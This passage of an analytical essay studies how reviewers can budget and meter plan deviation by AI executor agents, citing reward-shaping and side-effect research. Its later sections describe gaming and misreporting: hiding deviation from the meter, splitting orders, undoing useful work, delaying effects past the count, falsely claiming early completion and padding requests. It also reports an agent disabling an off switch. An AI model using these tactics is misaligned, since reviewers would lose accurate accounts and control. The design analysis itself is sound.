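Their model does not support letting the agency keep only part of what it saves. In the two-job example, the executor would save 0.4 of a unit instead of 1.5 if half of the carried units lapsed. This seems to conflict with Ofgem's practice of sharing savings, but the model assumes that Congress values spending exactly as the agency does and knows as much as the agency about its needs when setting the budget. Ofgem shares savings partly because it can't tell how much a company needs, and the smaller the company's share, the less an excessive allowance costs customers.

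### Unused tokens

A credit that depends on finishing the task correctly also breaks the equivalence. The executor is no longer guaranteed c·B, because it loses the credit for every unused unit if it fails. Experiments on the length of language models' answers compare this rule with two others, though answer length is only an analogy for deviation.

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to reason for a number of tokens stated in the prompt. Their rule called L1-Exact gives each answer a score of

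(1 if correct, 0 if wrong) − 0.0003 × |target − length|.

A correct answer that stops 1,000 tokens early scores 0.7, the same as one that runs 1,000 tokens over. Each unused token lowers the score, which is the opposite of a credit. The researchers wanted precise control over length and accepted that the model would keep going when a shorter answer would do. A plan executor trained this way would make pointless changes to use up its allowance.

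They then trained the same model further with a rule called L1-Max, which scores a correct answer as

0.5 + α × (limit − length),

held between 0 and 1, and gives a wrong answer 0 at any length. A correct answer exactly at the limit scores 0.5, so finishing early can double the score. If α is still 0.0003, the score reaches 1 at about 1,667 tokens below the limit, and shortening the answer further gains nothing. With a limit of 4,000, that happens at about 2,333 tokens. With a limit of 1,000 the score never gets there, so every token saved adds to the score of a correct answer.

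Neither a plain cap, such as Hou and colleagues' THINKPRUNE, nor LACONIC's penalty on the excess gives credit for unused tokens. Liu, Zhao and colleagues compared all four methods on DeepScaleR-1.5B, the model that Aggarwal and Welleck started from. The last two columns give mean lengths on MATH, an easier set of problems, and on problems from the AIME competition, the hardest set.

| Method | Effect of unused tokens | Correct answers | Mean tokens | MATH tokens | AIME tokens |
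|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1-Exact | Lower the score | 44.6% | 3,904 | 3,734 | 4,138 |
| L1-Max | Raise the score if correct | 45.4% | 2,231 | 1,912 | 2,979 |
| THINKPRUNE | None | 49.7% | 2,819 | 1,802 | 4,598 |
| LACONIC, budget 2,000 | None | 50.3% | 2,462 | 1,556 | 3,976 |

L1-Exact used nearly as many tokens on the easier problems as on the hardest. L1-Max used 43% fewer tokens overall and was slightly more accurate, so most of the tokens L1-Exact added to reach its target were probably useless. The two methods that ignored unused tokens adjusted answer length most to difficulty, with answers about two and a half times as long on AIME as on MATH.

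On AIME, LACONIC's models also solved about 35% of the problems, compared with 25% for L1-Max. The credit can't explain most of this gap by making L1-Max stop too soon, because L1-Exact gave longer answers than LACONIC's models and solved only 22%. Something else about the L1 training must have reduced accuracy, and the effect carried over to L1-Max because its training started from the L1-Exact model.

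In Aggarwal and Welleck's own tests with short answers, L1-Max averaged 46.2% accuracy with 720 tokens, against 41.2% with 758 for L1-Exact. The two models' answers were similar in length on all four sets of problems, though, so L1-Max's extra training may account for some of the improvement.

*HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes training another reasoning model with both rules in the same order. The developers used about 300 steps of L1-Exact to teach it to control its length, then about 100 steps of L1-Max to shorten its answers where possible. Penalizing unspent allowance may therefore be useful for teaching a model to measure what it uses, even if it makes a poor final objective. A developer could similarly train an executor in simulation to produce an exact amount of deviation, so that it learns to measure its own deviation, before switching to an objective that lets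 it stop early.

### Bonuses that do not grow with the saving

A credit doesn't have to grow with every unit saved. In *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) add a flat bonus of 0.5 to any correct answer within a target length. With a target of 4,096 tokens, correct answers of 400 and 4,000 tokens score the same, so the bonus doesn't reward shortening an answer that is already within the target. For correct answers, the bonus is equivalent to a fixed penalty of 0.5 for exceeding the target, since the two differ only by a constant.

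Even so, much of the allowance can go unused. When the same researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a plain maximum of 8,192 tokens and no bonus, its answers averaged only 2,915 tokens in testing, down from 10,177 before training. Accuracy fell from 56.9% to 55.3%. Versions of their bonus with targets that adapt to each question's difficulty did better on AIME problems, cutting length by 63% and raising accuracy by 6.1 points. A reviewer who wants executors to stay within an allowance without discouraging useful deviation below it could try a similar flat bonus.

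Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *HMPO*, let the model's own answers set the target. For each question, the model produces ten attempts, and the budget b is the median length of the correct ones. A correct answer of n tokens, where n is less than b, scores

min(1, cos(πn/2b) + 0.8).

Every other answer scores 0. A correct answer scores 1 up to about 87% of the median length, and the score falls towards 0.8 as the length approaches the median. The credit for finishing well below the budget is at most 0.2, so most of the incentive to be brief comes from the drop to zero at the median. If the correct answers to a question have 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens, only the shortest scores above 0.

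Taken literally, the formula also gives no reward when only one attempt is correct, because that answer's length is the median and only shorter answers are rewarded. So the model would learn nothing from the hardest questions, which it rarely solves. The budget also tightens during training, since shorter correct answers lower the median. An executor that foresaw this would have reason to deviate more now to protect its later allowances.

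The method still cut the length of Qwen3.5-9B's answers by 46% on five tests of mathematics, science, programming and following instructions, with accuracy almost unchanged at 82.8%. It shortened the 35-billion-parameter version's answers by 42%, with a loss of 0.7 points of accuracy, and the 122-billion-parameter version's by 19%, with a loss of 0.1 points. The best balance of length and accuracy came 16 to 24 steps into training runs of 40 to 60 steps, so tightening the budget for longer didn't help.

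Such a rule suits training, where a model can make ten attempts at every question and discard most of them, but it would be a poor way to score an executor's real jobs. If a reviewer set the allowance at the median deviation of past successful jobs and gave no reward for deviation at or above it, about half of equally successful future jobs would count as failures.

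## Underuse of the allowance

An executor underuses its allowance when it avoids a deviation the reviewer would have wanted. Unused units alone don't show that this has happened. In the ordinary job, an executor that stops at 4 units out of 10 leaves 6 unused and does what is best for the reviewer. In the serious disruption, where the best amount is 10, stopping at 4 units loses the reviewer 18. Even an executor that uses every unit can fall short, if it uses them on small improvements and has none left for a change the job requires.

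### An obstacle in the plan

Suppose a supplier has closed, and the executor needs 6 units of deviation to get round the problem and finish the job. The allowance is 10 units. Finishing is worth 40, and stopping is worth nothing. These units are easy to check, and each burdens the reviewer by only 2, so the reviewer gains 28 if the executor finishes.

| Objective | Score for finishing | Score for stopping | Executor's choice |
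|---|---|---|---|
| Hard cap of 10 | 40 | 0 | Finishes |
| Penalty of 8 per unit | −8 | 0 | Stops |
| Credit of 8 per unused unit | 72 | 80 | Stops |
| Credit of 8, paid only on completion | 72 | 0 | Finishes |

The penalty is 48 points, more than the task is worth, so finishing scores −8 and stopping scores 0. The ordinary credit gives the executor 80 points for doing nothing. The completion gate in the last row removes those points by giving the credit only if the executor finishes the task correctly. A similar gate on the penalty would leave the penalty scores unchanged.

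The gate corrects only the executor's decision about whether to finish. The executor still loses 8 points of credit for each optional change, so it skips a one-unit change that would add 5 points to the finished job, even though the reviewer would gain 3 from it. Someone also has to check that the work is finished, because a false claim of completion would otherwise earn the credit.

### Failed attempts in training

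Developers of language models often put a gate on length penalties. Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *FrogNano*, trained a small coding model, with 4 billion parameters, using a reward that considers length only when the model solves the task. For a solution of n tokens, the reward is

1 if n ≤ N, and 1 − α·ln(n/N) if n > N,

where N is a free amount and α sets the strength of the penalty. A failed attempt scores 0 at any length. A correct solution that runs into a limit on context, turns or time scores 0.5.

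The aim is to rank correct solutions by efficiency without discouraging exploration that fails. Suppose an untrained executor gets round the obstacle in one attempt out of five and uses 6 units on every attempt. If success earns 40 and every attempt incurs a penalty of 2 per unit, trying scores 0.2 × 40 − 12, or −4 on average, so the executor learns to stop at once and never improves. If only successful attempts incur the penalty, trying scores 0.2 × 28, or 5.6 on average, so the executor keeps practising. Once it succeeds every time, each attempt scores 28.

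Without a gate, training can also favour the shortest attempt when every attempt at a task fails. This may have happened when LACONIC collapsed to very short answers. Kim and colleagues discard any group of attempts that all had the same result before the length penalty was applied.

Their penalty is also mild. Each doubling of length beyond N lowers the score by about 0.69α, so if α were 0.1, a correct solution of length 10N would still score 0.77. They introduced the penalty in the third of five rounds of training, and it limited the number of tokens without noticeably reducing performance. A logarithmic penalty would only weakly restrain deviation, though, because each additional unit adds less to the penalty than the one before.

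*Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) tested the gate by comparing a length reward applied only to correct answers with one applied to all answers. The gated version was more accurate and, less obviously, produced shorter answers. The paper's explanation is that without the gate, a short wrong answer could receive about as much reward as a long correct one, which weakened the incentive to shorten correct answers.

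A gate doesn't help if the penalty cancels the reward for success. In one *ExpThink* (2026) experiment, overlong correct answers scored zero, the same as wrong ones, and the model learned to give very short answers that were mostly wrong. Raising the score for overlong correct answers to 0.3 restored only part of the lost accuracy.

Some rewards penalize wrong answers based on their length. *ERR+* (2026) penalizes wrong answers that are longer than the average attempt at the same question, but gives no bonus to shorter wrong ones. *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (2026) instead penalizes wrong answers that are shorter than a target length, so that the model keeps exploring. Whether a long wrong answer is waste or useful practice probably depends on how close the model is to solving the problem.

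A failed detour from the plan harms nobody in a simulation. On a real job, however, the executor that succeeds one time in five leaves the reviewer with a burden of 12 after each attempt, for an average loss of 4. A gated objective leaves that loss out of the executor's score, so a gate that suits training may encourage too many attempts that are likely to fail on real jobs.

### The same detour at a higher burden

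Suppose each of the 6 units places a burden of 8 on the reviewer, perhaps because the replacement supplier needs a legal check. Finishing is then a net loss of 8. The executor with the penalty rightly stops, but the one with the gated credit finishes, because it still scores 72 for finishing and 0 for stopping.

No fixed rate handles both cases. Any penalty below about 6.67 makes the executor finish in both, and any higher penalty makes it stop in both. With a gated credit, the executor finishes at every rate, since completing the job within the allowance always scores more than zero. Changing the cap doesn't help either, because a cap of 6 or more permits both detours and a lower one blocks both. The value of the job and the number of units are the same in the two cases, so the executor scores them the same way.

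A company's headquarters faces a similar difficulty when it budgets for divisions whose prospects it doesn't know. Harris and Raviv (1996), in *The Capital Budgeting Process, Incentives, and Information*, found that such budgets can produce too little investment when capital is highly productive and too much when it isn't. Headquarters is uncertain about the benefit of spending, whereas the executor is uncertain about the cost.

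A better meter could distinguish these cases. If it counted each easily checked unit as a quarter of a unit, the easily checked detour would measure 1.5 units. At 8 points per unit, the penalty would be 12 points, and the executor would finish with 28. But the reviewer would have to predict which changes will be easy to check, and the executor can ask when that isn't possible.

### The value and cost of asking

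Suppose the cheap and expensive detours are equally likely. An executor that always finishes gives the reviewer an average gain of 10, and one that always stops gives nothing. If the executor asks and the reviewer answers correctly, it finishes only in the cheap case, for an average gain of 14 minus the cost of asking. Asking therefore gains the reviewer up to 4 more than always finishing and up to 14 more than always stopping.

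More generally, let q be the probability that the detour is cheap, and a the cost of asking. Asking is the best policy when

a < 8(1 − q) and a < 28q.

If the detour uses little of the allowance nine times out of ten, a question is worth less than 0.8, and the executor should usually proceed without asking. A question is worth the most, about 6.2, when q is about 0.22 and the reviewer would otherwise be indifferent between finishing and stopping.

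Whether the executor has a reason to ask the reviewer depends on its objective. Under a penalty of 8 per unit, it would stop and score 0, but if the reviewer agrees to lower the penalty to 2 per unit for this detour, it scores 28. Under a cap of 10 or a gated credit, it can finish without permission, and the reviewer's answer could only prevent that, so it has no incentive to ask. A reviewer who uses either of those designs has to require the executor to ask before making certain kinds of change.

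*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models asking with costs for interrupting the person, for the time spent answering, and for each period of delay. Suppose the reviewer has a one-in-four chance of being available in any given hour, so that an answer takes four hours on average. If each hour of delay costs 1, the interruption 0.5 and the answer 1, asking costs 5.5, which is more than the 4 it is worth to a reviewer whose executor would otherwise always finish. But if the executor has three hours of other useful work and asks before starting it, the question delays the job by only about 1.7 hours on average. The cost falls to about 3.2, and asking becomes worthwhile. Wang and colleagues likewise find that an agent with other work to do can be better off asking earlier.

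The cost rises when several agents share one reviewer, because each question may delay another. Wang and colleagues prove that no rule based on each task separately can always put the questions in the best order. Their method, which estimates how much each pair of tasks delays the other, reduced total cost by 18% to 31% on average compared with three common rules in 864 synthetic cases. They assume the reviewer's answers are always correct.

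Asking too often can also make the answers less useful. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts may have deserved approval. But if a reviewer approved 93% of detours regardless of their burden, asking would yield an average of 9.3 minus the cost of asking, which is worse than letting the executor finish every time. Parkinson and colleagues propose giving an agent a budget for extra access rights and sending its owner one combined request when the budget runs out. They haven't tested the idea, but a reviewer could handle deviation the same way, answering one request each time an allowance runs out and none for the changes within it.

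Limiting the number of questions is another option. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, tested eight language models on customer-service tasks in which simulated users revealed their preferences only when asked. Each question used one unit of the user's attention, plus up to one more if it was hard to read and up to one more if it was avoidable. Limits of one to three questions cut the attention used by 36–73%, and agents still earned 86–94% of the reward they earned with unlimited questions. So the limits mostly removed questions of little value, but also some that were worth asking.

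When questions remain burdensome, the reviewer can set a larger allowance and accept some unwanted detours. In *Capital Budgeting and Delegation*, Harris and Raviv (1998) reach the corresponding result for companies, where senior managers delegate more decisions when investigating each project costs more.

### Telling an agent about its cap

Telling an executor the size of its allowance might reduce the need for questions if the executor could then avoid underuse by pacing itself. Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues (2026) tested this for token budgets in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, using 5,835 runs of coding agents. The main comparison used 136 small Python programs with bugs. Some runs had a cap of 1,532 tokens, enough for about two attempts, and some agents received a sentence stating that budget. To check whether any added sentence would have the same effect, the researchers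 gave other agents an unrelated sentence saying that the task was part of a batch of automated evaluations.

| Condition | Tasks solved | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|
| No cap, no added sentence | 73.5% | 13,720 |
| No cap, budget stated | 76.5% | 12,136 |
| Cap, no added sentence | 53.5% | 1,179 |
| Cap, unrelated sentence | 60.7% | 992 |
| Cap, budget stated | 57.9% | 1,053 |

The cap reduced the share of tasks solved by 20 percentage points and cut the tokens per solved task to about a twelfth. A quarter of the uncapped runs continued until they reached a hidden safety ceiling of 40,000 tokens, and these runs must account for most of the tokens in the first row. Most of the saving therefore seems to have come from ending runs that were failing anyway, and the loss from ending runs that would have succeeded with another attempt or two. On a smaller set of 18 tasks, the agents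 solved 63.0% with enough tokens for one attempt, 70.8% with enough for two and 82.4% with enough for four.

Stating the budget helped no more than adding an unrelated sentence. Compared with no added sentence, stating the budget raised the share solved by 4.4 points and the unrelated sentence raised it by 7.2, a difference of −2.8 points (95% confidence interval −6.2 to 0.7). A countdown after each turn also did no better than an unrelated message. An added message of any kind might therefore have produced part of the two-point gain that Liu, Wang and colleagues found when they gave web-search agents a running count.

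The experiment is a narrow test of disclosure. The main model had 30 billion parameters and ran in a compressed 4-bit form. A second model, with 4 billion parameters, solved 11.1% of its tasks without a cap and none with a cap. The agents had to submit a complete program on every turn, so with one or two attempts they had little to pace. Disclosure may work better after training. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026), untrained models used stated budgets poorly, and training with rewards that depended on the budget improved both success and compliance.

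### Recognising a shortfall in time

An executor that knows its allowance still has to predict how much the rest of the job will need. Suppose it spends 6 of its 10 units on optional improvements, then meets an obstacle and needs 6 units when it has only 4 left. If it had expected the obstacle, it could have saved the units or asked for more before making the improvements.

In the BAGEN experiments, Lin and colleagues recorded complete runs by five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 Instant, on four kinds of task. They then replayed each run up to each turn and asked the same model to estimate a range for how much more it would need to spend, or to declare the task impossible. In all 20 combinations of model and task, the models underestimated this amount more often than they overestimated it. On runs that failed, they predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60%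 of the budget. The predictions became much more pessimistic only in the last fifth.

Although the warnings came late, stopping each run at the first "impossible" prediction saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model. It also lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 points. Those lost successes are a form of underuse, because the agent gave up on tasks it would have finished. If the executor asked for more allowance instead of stopping, the reviewer could catch such mistakes but would have to answer more questions. Lin and colleagues leave uses of the signal beyond early stopping to future work.

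Training improved a model's predictions of whether it would succeed more than its estimates of remaining usage. On a box-pushing puzzle, fine-tuning raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy at predicting whether it would succeed from 25.5% to about 90%. After further training, its estimated ranges contained the true remaining usage only 47% of the time. By analogy, an executor might learn to recognise that its allowance is too small well before it can tell the reviewer how many more units it needs.

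### Agents with a way to ask for help

Recognising a problem doesn't guarantee that an agent will ask about it. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models software repairs that they could not complete without outside help, for example because the source folder was read-only. Each run was limited to 80 steps, and the agents could end a run and report that their work was unverified. On average, they had enough evidence of the problem after 7.5 steps but made 38.9 more tool calls, and 34.0% of the runs continued to the limit.

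The researchers then added a tool for handing the problem to a human, with instructions for using it. The share of runs that reached the limit fell to 6.7%, and the number of later tool calls fell to 17.5. The tool also caused some agents to give up too soon. In ten runs with a temporary fault, the agent asked for help and submitted no repair, although the system would have recovered after two failed calls. Nine of these runs involved GPT-5.6 Terra, whose success rate on temporary faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%.

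Some models rarely asked. The smaller of two Qwen coding models used the tool in only 19.7% of the runs where it was needed. In a separate test on new tasks, software that pointed out the accumulated evidence raised that model's rate of asking from 16.3% to 42.5%. A script then fixed the problem after each accepted request, and the share of blocked tasks the model eventually solved rose from 7.6% to 21.8%. Training models to ask better questions may also help. Scale AI's *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) found that leading coding agents were poor at judging when to ask, but that training a 32-billion-parameter model on the quality of its questions improved its judgement and its success rate.

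The content of a request matters as well as its timing. Chen and colleagues used a language model to rate 3,149 of the agents' requests and found that 74.1% gave the recipient enough information to act. Nearly all of them described the problem and the help required, but 35.7% did not fully explain what the agent had already done and checked. Without that information in a request for more allowance, the reviewer would be unable to judge whether the extra units would finish the job or only extend a failing attempt.

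## Gaming the accounting of deviation

An executor is scored on the meter's reading of its deviation, so it can raise its score by lowering the reading without deviating less. It can also gain by obtaining a larger allowance than it needs. Neither kind of gaming requires an intent to deceive, because training that rewards low readings will favour any behaviour that produces them. The strength of the incentive to game the accounting depends on the objective.

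### The value of a hidden unit

Suppose the executor in the example can hide some of its deviation from the meter. Under a cap of 10, hiding one unit lets it make an eleventh change, which adds 1.5 to its score. Hiding a second adds 0.5. Hiding more gains nothing, because it has then made every change that helps. Under a penalty of 8 per unit, hiding each of the first four units avoids 8 points of penalty, and hiding more lets the executor make changes it would otherwise have skipped.

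| Units the executor can hide | Gain under a cap of 10 | Gain under a penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 8 |
| 2 | 2 | 16 |
| 4 | 2 | 32 |
| 8 | 2 | 56 |
| 12 | 2 | 64 |

A credit of 8 gives the same gains as the penalty. An executor that can hide 12 units will deviate by 12 under any of the three designs, which leaves the reviewer 24 worse off than with no deviation. The designs differ in how much effort the executor would put into hiding. If hiding each unit takes 3 points off the executor's score, hiding isn't worthwhile under the cap. Under the penalty, the executor hides all its deviation and stops at 9 units, because a tenth would add only 2.5 points before that deduction. Raising the penalty from 8 to 20 would change nothing, because it doesn't apply to hidden units.

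Spot checks also need a larger fine under a per-unit penalty than under the cap. If they catch one hidden unit in ten, the fine has to exceed 80 points to deter hiding under a penalty of 8 points per unit. Under the cap, a fine of just over 15 points is enough.

A tight cap loses this advantage. Hiding the first unit of deviation raises the score by roughly the shadow price. Under a cap of 2, the gain is 9.5, more than hiding it would save under a penalty of 8. In the serious disruption, the gain is 7.5 even under a cap of 10.

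### Thresholds and meters that stop counting

Many meters ignore small changes so that the reviewer doesn't have to check them. Suppose a meter counts one unit for each full £1,000 by which a purchase departs from the plan. An executor that wants to spend £4,500 on different equipment uses 4 units if it places one order and none if it places five orders of £900. Under a penalty of 8 points per unit, splitting the order avoids a 32-point penalty and gives the reviewer more orders to check. Under a cap, the executor gains from splitting only if it needs those 4 units for something else.

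Adding related changes together before applying the threshold removes the incentive to split them, but someone has to decide which changes are related. A meter that squares the size of each change also encourages splitting, since one change of size 4 counts as 16 while four changes of size 1 count as 4 in total. Counting every change as one unit regardless of size encourages the executor to combine several changes into one large one.

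A meter can also stop counting once it reaches a maximum. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) tested penalties for side effects in small simulated grids. One meter measured how hard it would be to return to an earlier state. Any irreversible action produced the maximum reading, so breaking a hundred vases counted no more than breaking one. In a puzzle where the agent had to move a box out of its way, every option gave the maximum reading, and the agent pushed the box into a corner from which nobody could recover it. With meters that measured how many other states or goals the agent had made unreachable, it took a slightly longer and safer route.

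A plan meter that records only whether the executor has changed the plan has the same defect. With a penalty of 8 for any change, the executor makes all 12 units of deviation and scores 64.

### Effects that the meter doesn't cover

Suppose a part is late, and the executor can either switch supplier or postpone a product launch by a week. Switching adds 9 to its score and burdens the reviewer by 8, while postponing adds 6 and burdens the reviewer by 20. The meter counts changes of supplier but not changes of date. Without a penalty, the executor switches supplier, and the reviewer gains 1. With a penalty of 8, switching scores 1 and postponing scores 6, so the executor postpones the launch, and the reviewer loses 14 instead of gaining 1. Under a cap, the executor would postpone only if it had no units left.

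The executor might also ask another agent to make the change. A meter that records only the executor's own actions would still read zero, so the reviewer needs one that counts the actions of every agent that does part of the work.

Some meters count losses but not gains. In another of the grids that Krakovna and colleagues used, the agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise end the run before it reached its goal. When the meter compared the agent's situation with what would have happened if it had done nothing, the agent disabled the switch if the meter counted only reductions in what the agent could achieve, but not if it also counted increases. A plan meter that counts only damage could similarly miss an executor that gives itself access to more accounts, but counting increases can also discourage useful changes.

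### Undoing useful work

A meter that compares the world with a baseline gives the executor a reason to restore the baseline after earning its reward. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting, and demonstrate it with a vase on a conveyor belt that will break if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off the belt.

The penalty measured deviation from what would have happened if the agent had never acted. In this case the vase would have broken, so a safe vase counted as a side effect and the agent kept losing points for it. Under several versions of the deviation measure, the agent took the vase off the belt, collected the 50 points and put the vase back, even at the best of the eight penalty rates tested, which ranged from 0.1 to 300. The rate hardly matters, because once the agent has its points, any penalty above zero favours putting the vase back. A measure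 that counted only irreversible losses avoided the problem, since taking a vase off a belt is reversible.

Suppose an approved plan contains a customer's old address. The plan executor corrects the company's records, the parcel arrives, and the executor's score rises by 9. If the meter compares the final records with the plan, keeping the correction incurs a per-unit penalty of 8 points. Restoring the wrong address therefore raises the executor's total from 1 to 9, but sends the next parcel to the wrong house. Under a hard cap, the executor would restore the old address only if it needed that unit of deviation for another change.

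A running count removes this incentive, because changing the address back counts as a second deviation. The agent with the vase also stopped putting it back when the baseline was changed to what would have happened if the agent had done nothing in place of its latest action. Under this "stepwise" baseline, each action is penalized once, and undoing it later doesn't cancel the penalty.

But some changes ought to be undone. Lindner and colleagues discuss an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind may knock over a vase inside. A stepwise meter that predicts this damage penalizes the agent when it opens the door, and closing the door afterwards does not reduce the penalty. Lindner and colleagues distinguish between undoing a means to the task, such as opening the door, and undoing the task's intended result.

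One proposed remedy is to keep rewarding the agent as long as the task stays done. The executor would then earn its 9 points only if the address was still correct at the end of the month. Lindner and colleagues object that the continuing reward may outweigh penalties for other harm, that some tasks have no definite finished state, and that an agent that is still earning reward has a reason to avoid being shut down. For tasks with a clear goal, they suggest mapping cause and effect, so that the agent may not interfere with the consequences of the goal but may reverse anything else, though they leave the general problem open.

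### Effects after the count

Stepwise comparison lets an agent avoid having effects counted by delaying them. If an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still intact at the next count. By the time it breaks, doing nothing at that step would also have led to a broken vase, so the meter records no change. An executor could similarly schedule a program to delete old files the day after the reviewer's final count.

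Krakovna and colleagues deal with this by predicting what would happen if the agent did nothing more after each action, and comparing that with the prediction for doing nothing in the first place. The predictions have to extend far enough, since a comparison at one later moment misses anything that happens after it. They also require an assumption about how the agent will act later. Lindner and colleagues object that if the agent is assumed to do nothing after jumping, it can't prepare to land. An executor halfway through moving a database would be penalized for leaving it broken, even though its next step would complete the move. Lindner and colleagues suggest predicting from the agent's actual policy instead, though an executor could then lower its measured deviation by changing the prediction of what it will do later.

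An executor can also keep deviations from being counted by claiming completion early. In the example of the closed supplier, finishing is worth 40 and needs 6 units of deviation. With a credit of 8 per unused unit from an allowance of 10, paid only on completion, an honest executor scores 72. If it makes two of the changes, reports that the job is finished and makes the other four as "follow-up work", it scores 104. Under a plain penalty of 8 per unit, doing this raises its score from −8 to 24. Under a cap of 10, it gains nothing. A completion gate prevents this only if someone checks the work before the count closes and counts any later changes against the same plan.

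### Moving the baseline

The baseline can also give the executor a reason to interfere with other people's work. Krakovna and colleagues placed a dish of sushi on a conveyor belt that carried it towards a hungry customer. The agent had to reach a goal elsewhere, and leaving the sushi alone took no extra steps. When the baseline was the starting state, with the dish uneaten, two of the three kinds of meter led the agent to take the sushi off the belt. Without a penalty, it usually left the dish alone. Similarly, if a plan meter compares the final project with the plan, a colleague's improvements count as the executor's deviation, and the executor can lower its measured deviation by reverting them.

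Doing nothing is a poor baseline for measuring deviation when it would be disastrous. If the driver of a car on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes and any coffee in it spills, so an agent driving the car would incur no penalty for spilling the coffee. Similarly, if a plan has failed so badly that stopping would corrupt a database, a meter with this baseline won't count the corruption when the executor causes it.

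An executor may also be able to create the conditions that excuse a change. Suppose the meter doesn't count forced changes, such as replacing a hotel that is no longer available. A different hotel would raise the executor's score by 5, but switching while the original reservation is valid carries a penalty of 8. If the executor lets the reservation expire, the change is forced and it gains the 5 points without a penalty. To prevent this, the meter would have to count letting the reservation expire as a deviation.

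A related problem arose in the debate on attainable utility preservation, the side-effect measure that Turner and colleagues used in SafeLife. It penalizes an agent for changing its ability to achieve other goals. Suppose a robot's direct route to its goal passes a red button that it does not intend to press. Its ability to press the button is valued at 5 at the start, 8 at the closest point on the route and 5 again at the end. The robot loses 3 points as it approaches the button and 3 as it moves away, for a total of 6. If it first makes itself permanently unable to reach the button, it loses 5 points once and no more as it passes. The robot can therefore reduce its measured change by giving up an ability it never intended to use.

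One commenter on *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, an essay from that debate, questions whether such an action can carry no penalty or be missing from the model of what the agent can do. Leaving it out of the model would be a separate mistake in the specification. The commenter adds that this kind of evasion seems to depend on what calculates the penalty. A reviewer should therefore not let the executor supply the list of alternatives used to measure its deviation.

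More simply, the executor can move the baseline by having the reviewer approve a new plan. If the reviewer approves a new version each week and the cap allows 10 units of change from the last approved version, the plan can be 50 units from the original after five weeks. A vague plan has a similar effect, because an executor told to "choose a suitable supplier" can choose any suitable supplier without deviating. An executor that helps write its own plans therefore has a reason to leave them vague. The reviewer can keep the original plan as a second baseline and require that plan to specify the choices that matter.

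### Padding

Reviewers often have to ask the executor how much deviation a job will need. Padding the answer raises the executor's score if unspent allowance earns credit, and gives it a reserve under a hard cap. If the reviewer responds by halving every request, an executor that needs 6 units will ask for 12, and one that honestly asks for 6 will get 3.

*The new Soviet incentive model* (Weitzman, 1976) describes the same problem between Soviet planners and factories. Managers tried to persuade planners that their factories could produce little, because a low target made a bonus easier to earn. Planners needed teams of assessors to work out what was possible, and the two sides argued over targets. Abolishing targets and paying only for output would have removed the reason to mislead, but planners had to know in advance what each factory would supply. A per-unit penalty likewise has no allowance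 to pad, but the reviewer can't use it to work out how much checking time to set aside.

A Soviet reform that began in 1971 let each enterprise choose its own target, with a bonus that depended on both the target and the result. Weitzman notes that the same method could elicit honest cost estimates from government contractors. It can be adapted to deviation. The executor pays β points for each unit it requests, gets α back for each requested unit it doesn't use, and pays γ for each unit beyond its request. If it requests r units and needs n, it pays

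βr − α(r − n) when n is at most r, and

βr + γ(n − r) when n is greater than r.

The rates must satisfy α < β < γ. Suppose they are 2, 4 and 10, and the executor knows it will need 6 units.

| Units requested | Paid for the request | Refund or surcharge | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | +20 | 36 |
| 6 | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| 8 | 32 | −4 | 28 |
| 10 | 40 | −8 | 32 |

The executor scores best by honestly requesting the number of units it needs. Each extra unit it requests loses 4 points and earns back only 2, while each needed unit it leaves out saves 4 points but later loses 10.

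When the need is uncertain, let q be the probability that the request will be enough. Requesting one more unit costs β. With probability q the unit goes unused and returns α, and otherwise it saves a surcharge of γ. The executor keeps adding units until the cost equals the average benefit:

β = αq + γ(1 − q).

Solving for q gives

q = (γ − β)/(γ − α).

With rates of 2, 4 and 10, q is 6/8, so the executor requests an amount it expects to be enough 75% of the time. If the need is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12 units, it requests 9, and its net charge averages 33. Requesting either 6 or 12 would raise the average to 36.

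The reviewer can choose how cautious the requests are. For example, raising the surcharge from 10 to 22 would raise q to 90%. The official Soviet guidelines set γ at least 30% above β and α at least 30% below it. When both margins are exactly 30%, q is 50% and the executor requests its median need.

Weitzman recommended matching the rates to real costs and benefits. For a reviewer, β would be the burden of a unit that the executor announced and used, α what the reviewer recovers when a reserved unit goes unused, and γ the burden of a unit used without being announced. He found no sign that Soviet planners had set their rates this way, and enterprises reportedly struggled to understand the scheme. He concluded that it looked clever but was unproven in practice.

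### Limits of truthful requests

The 75% result assumes that the need is outside the executor's control. Once the executor has made its request, it loses only the refund, α, for each requested unit it uses. If it has requested 9 units and the job turns out to be ordinary, it uses all 9, because even the last is worth more than 2. The reviewer loses 4.5. Even if the request was honest, it has done little to restrain the deviation.

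Raising each rate by 6, to 8, 10 and 16, leaves q at 75% and makes this executor stop at 4 units, the best amount. This is the same as adding an ordinary penalty of 6 per unit used. But an executor that can choose how much to deviate may no longer follow the 75% rule, because it can do without an extra unit when the surcharge exceeds the unit's value.

The scheme also fails if the executor loses too few points by hiding units. If it loses 3 points for each unit it hides, less than the 4 it loses for each unit it requests, it requests nothing and hides everything. If it loses 6 points for each hidden unit, 6 replaces the surcharge of 10 in the formula, and q falls to 50%. The executor then requests its median need and hides any excess, so the reviewer never sees an overrun. Weitzman makes the same substitution for extra effort, but in his case the effort is a benefit, because a factory that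 works harder to reach its target really does produce more.

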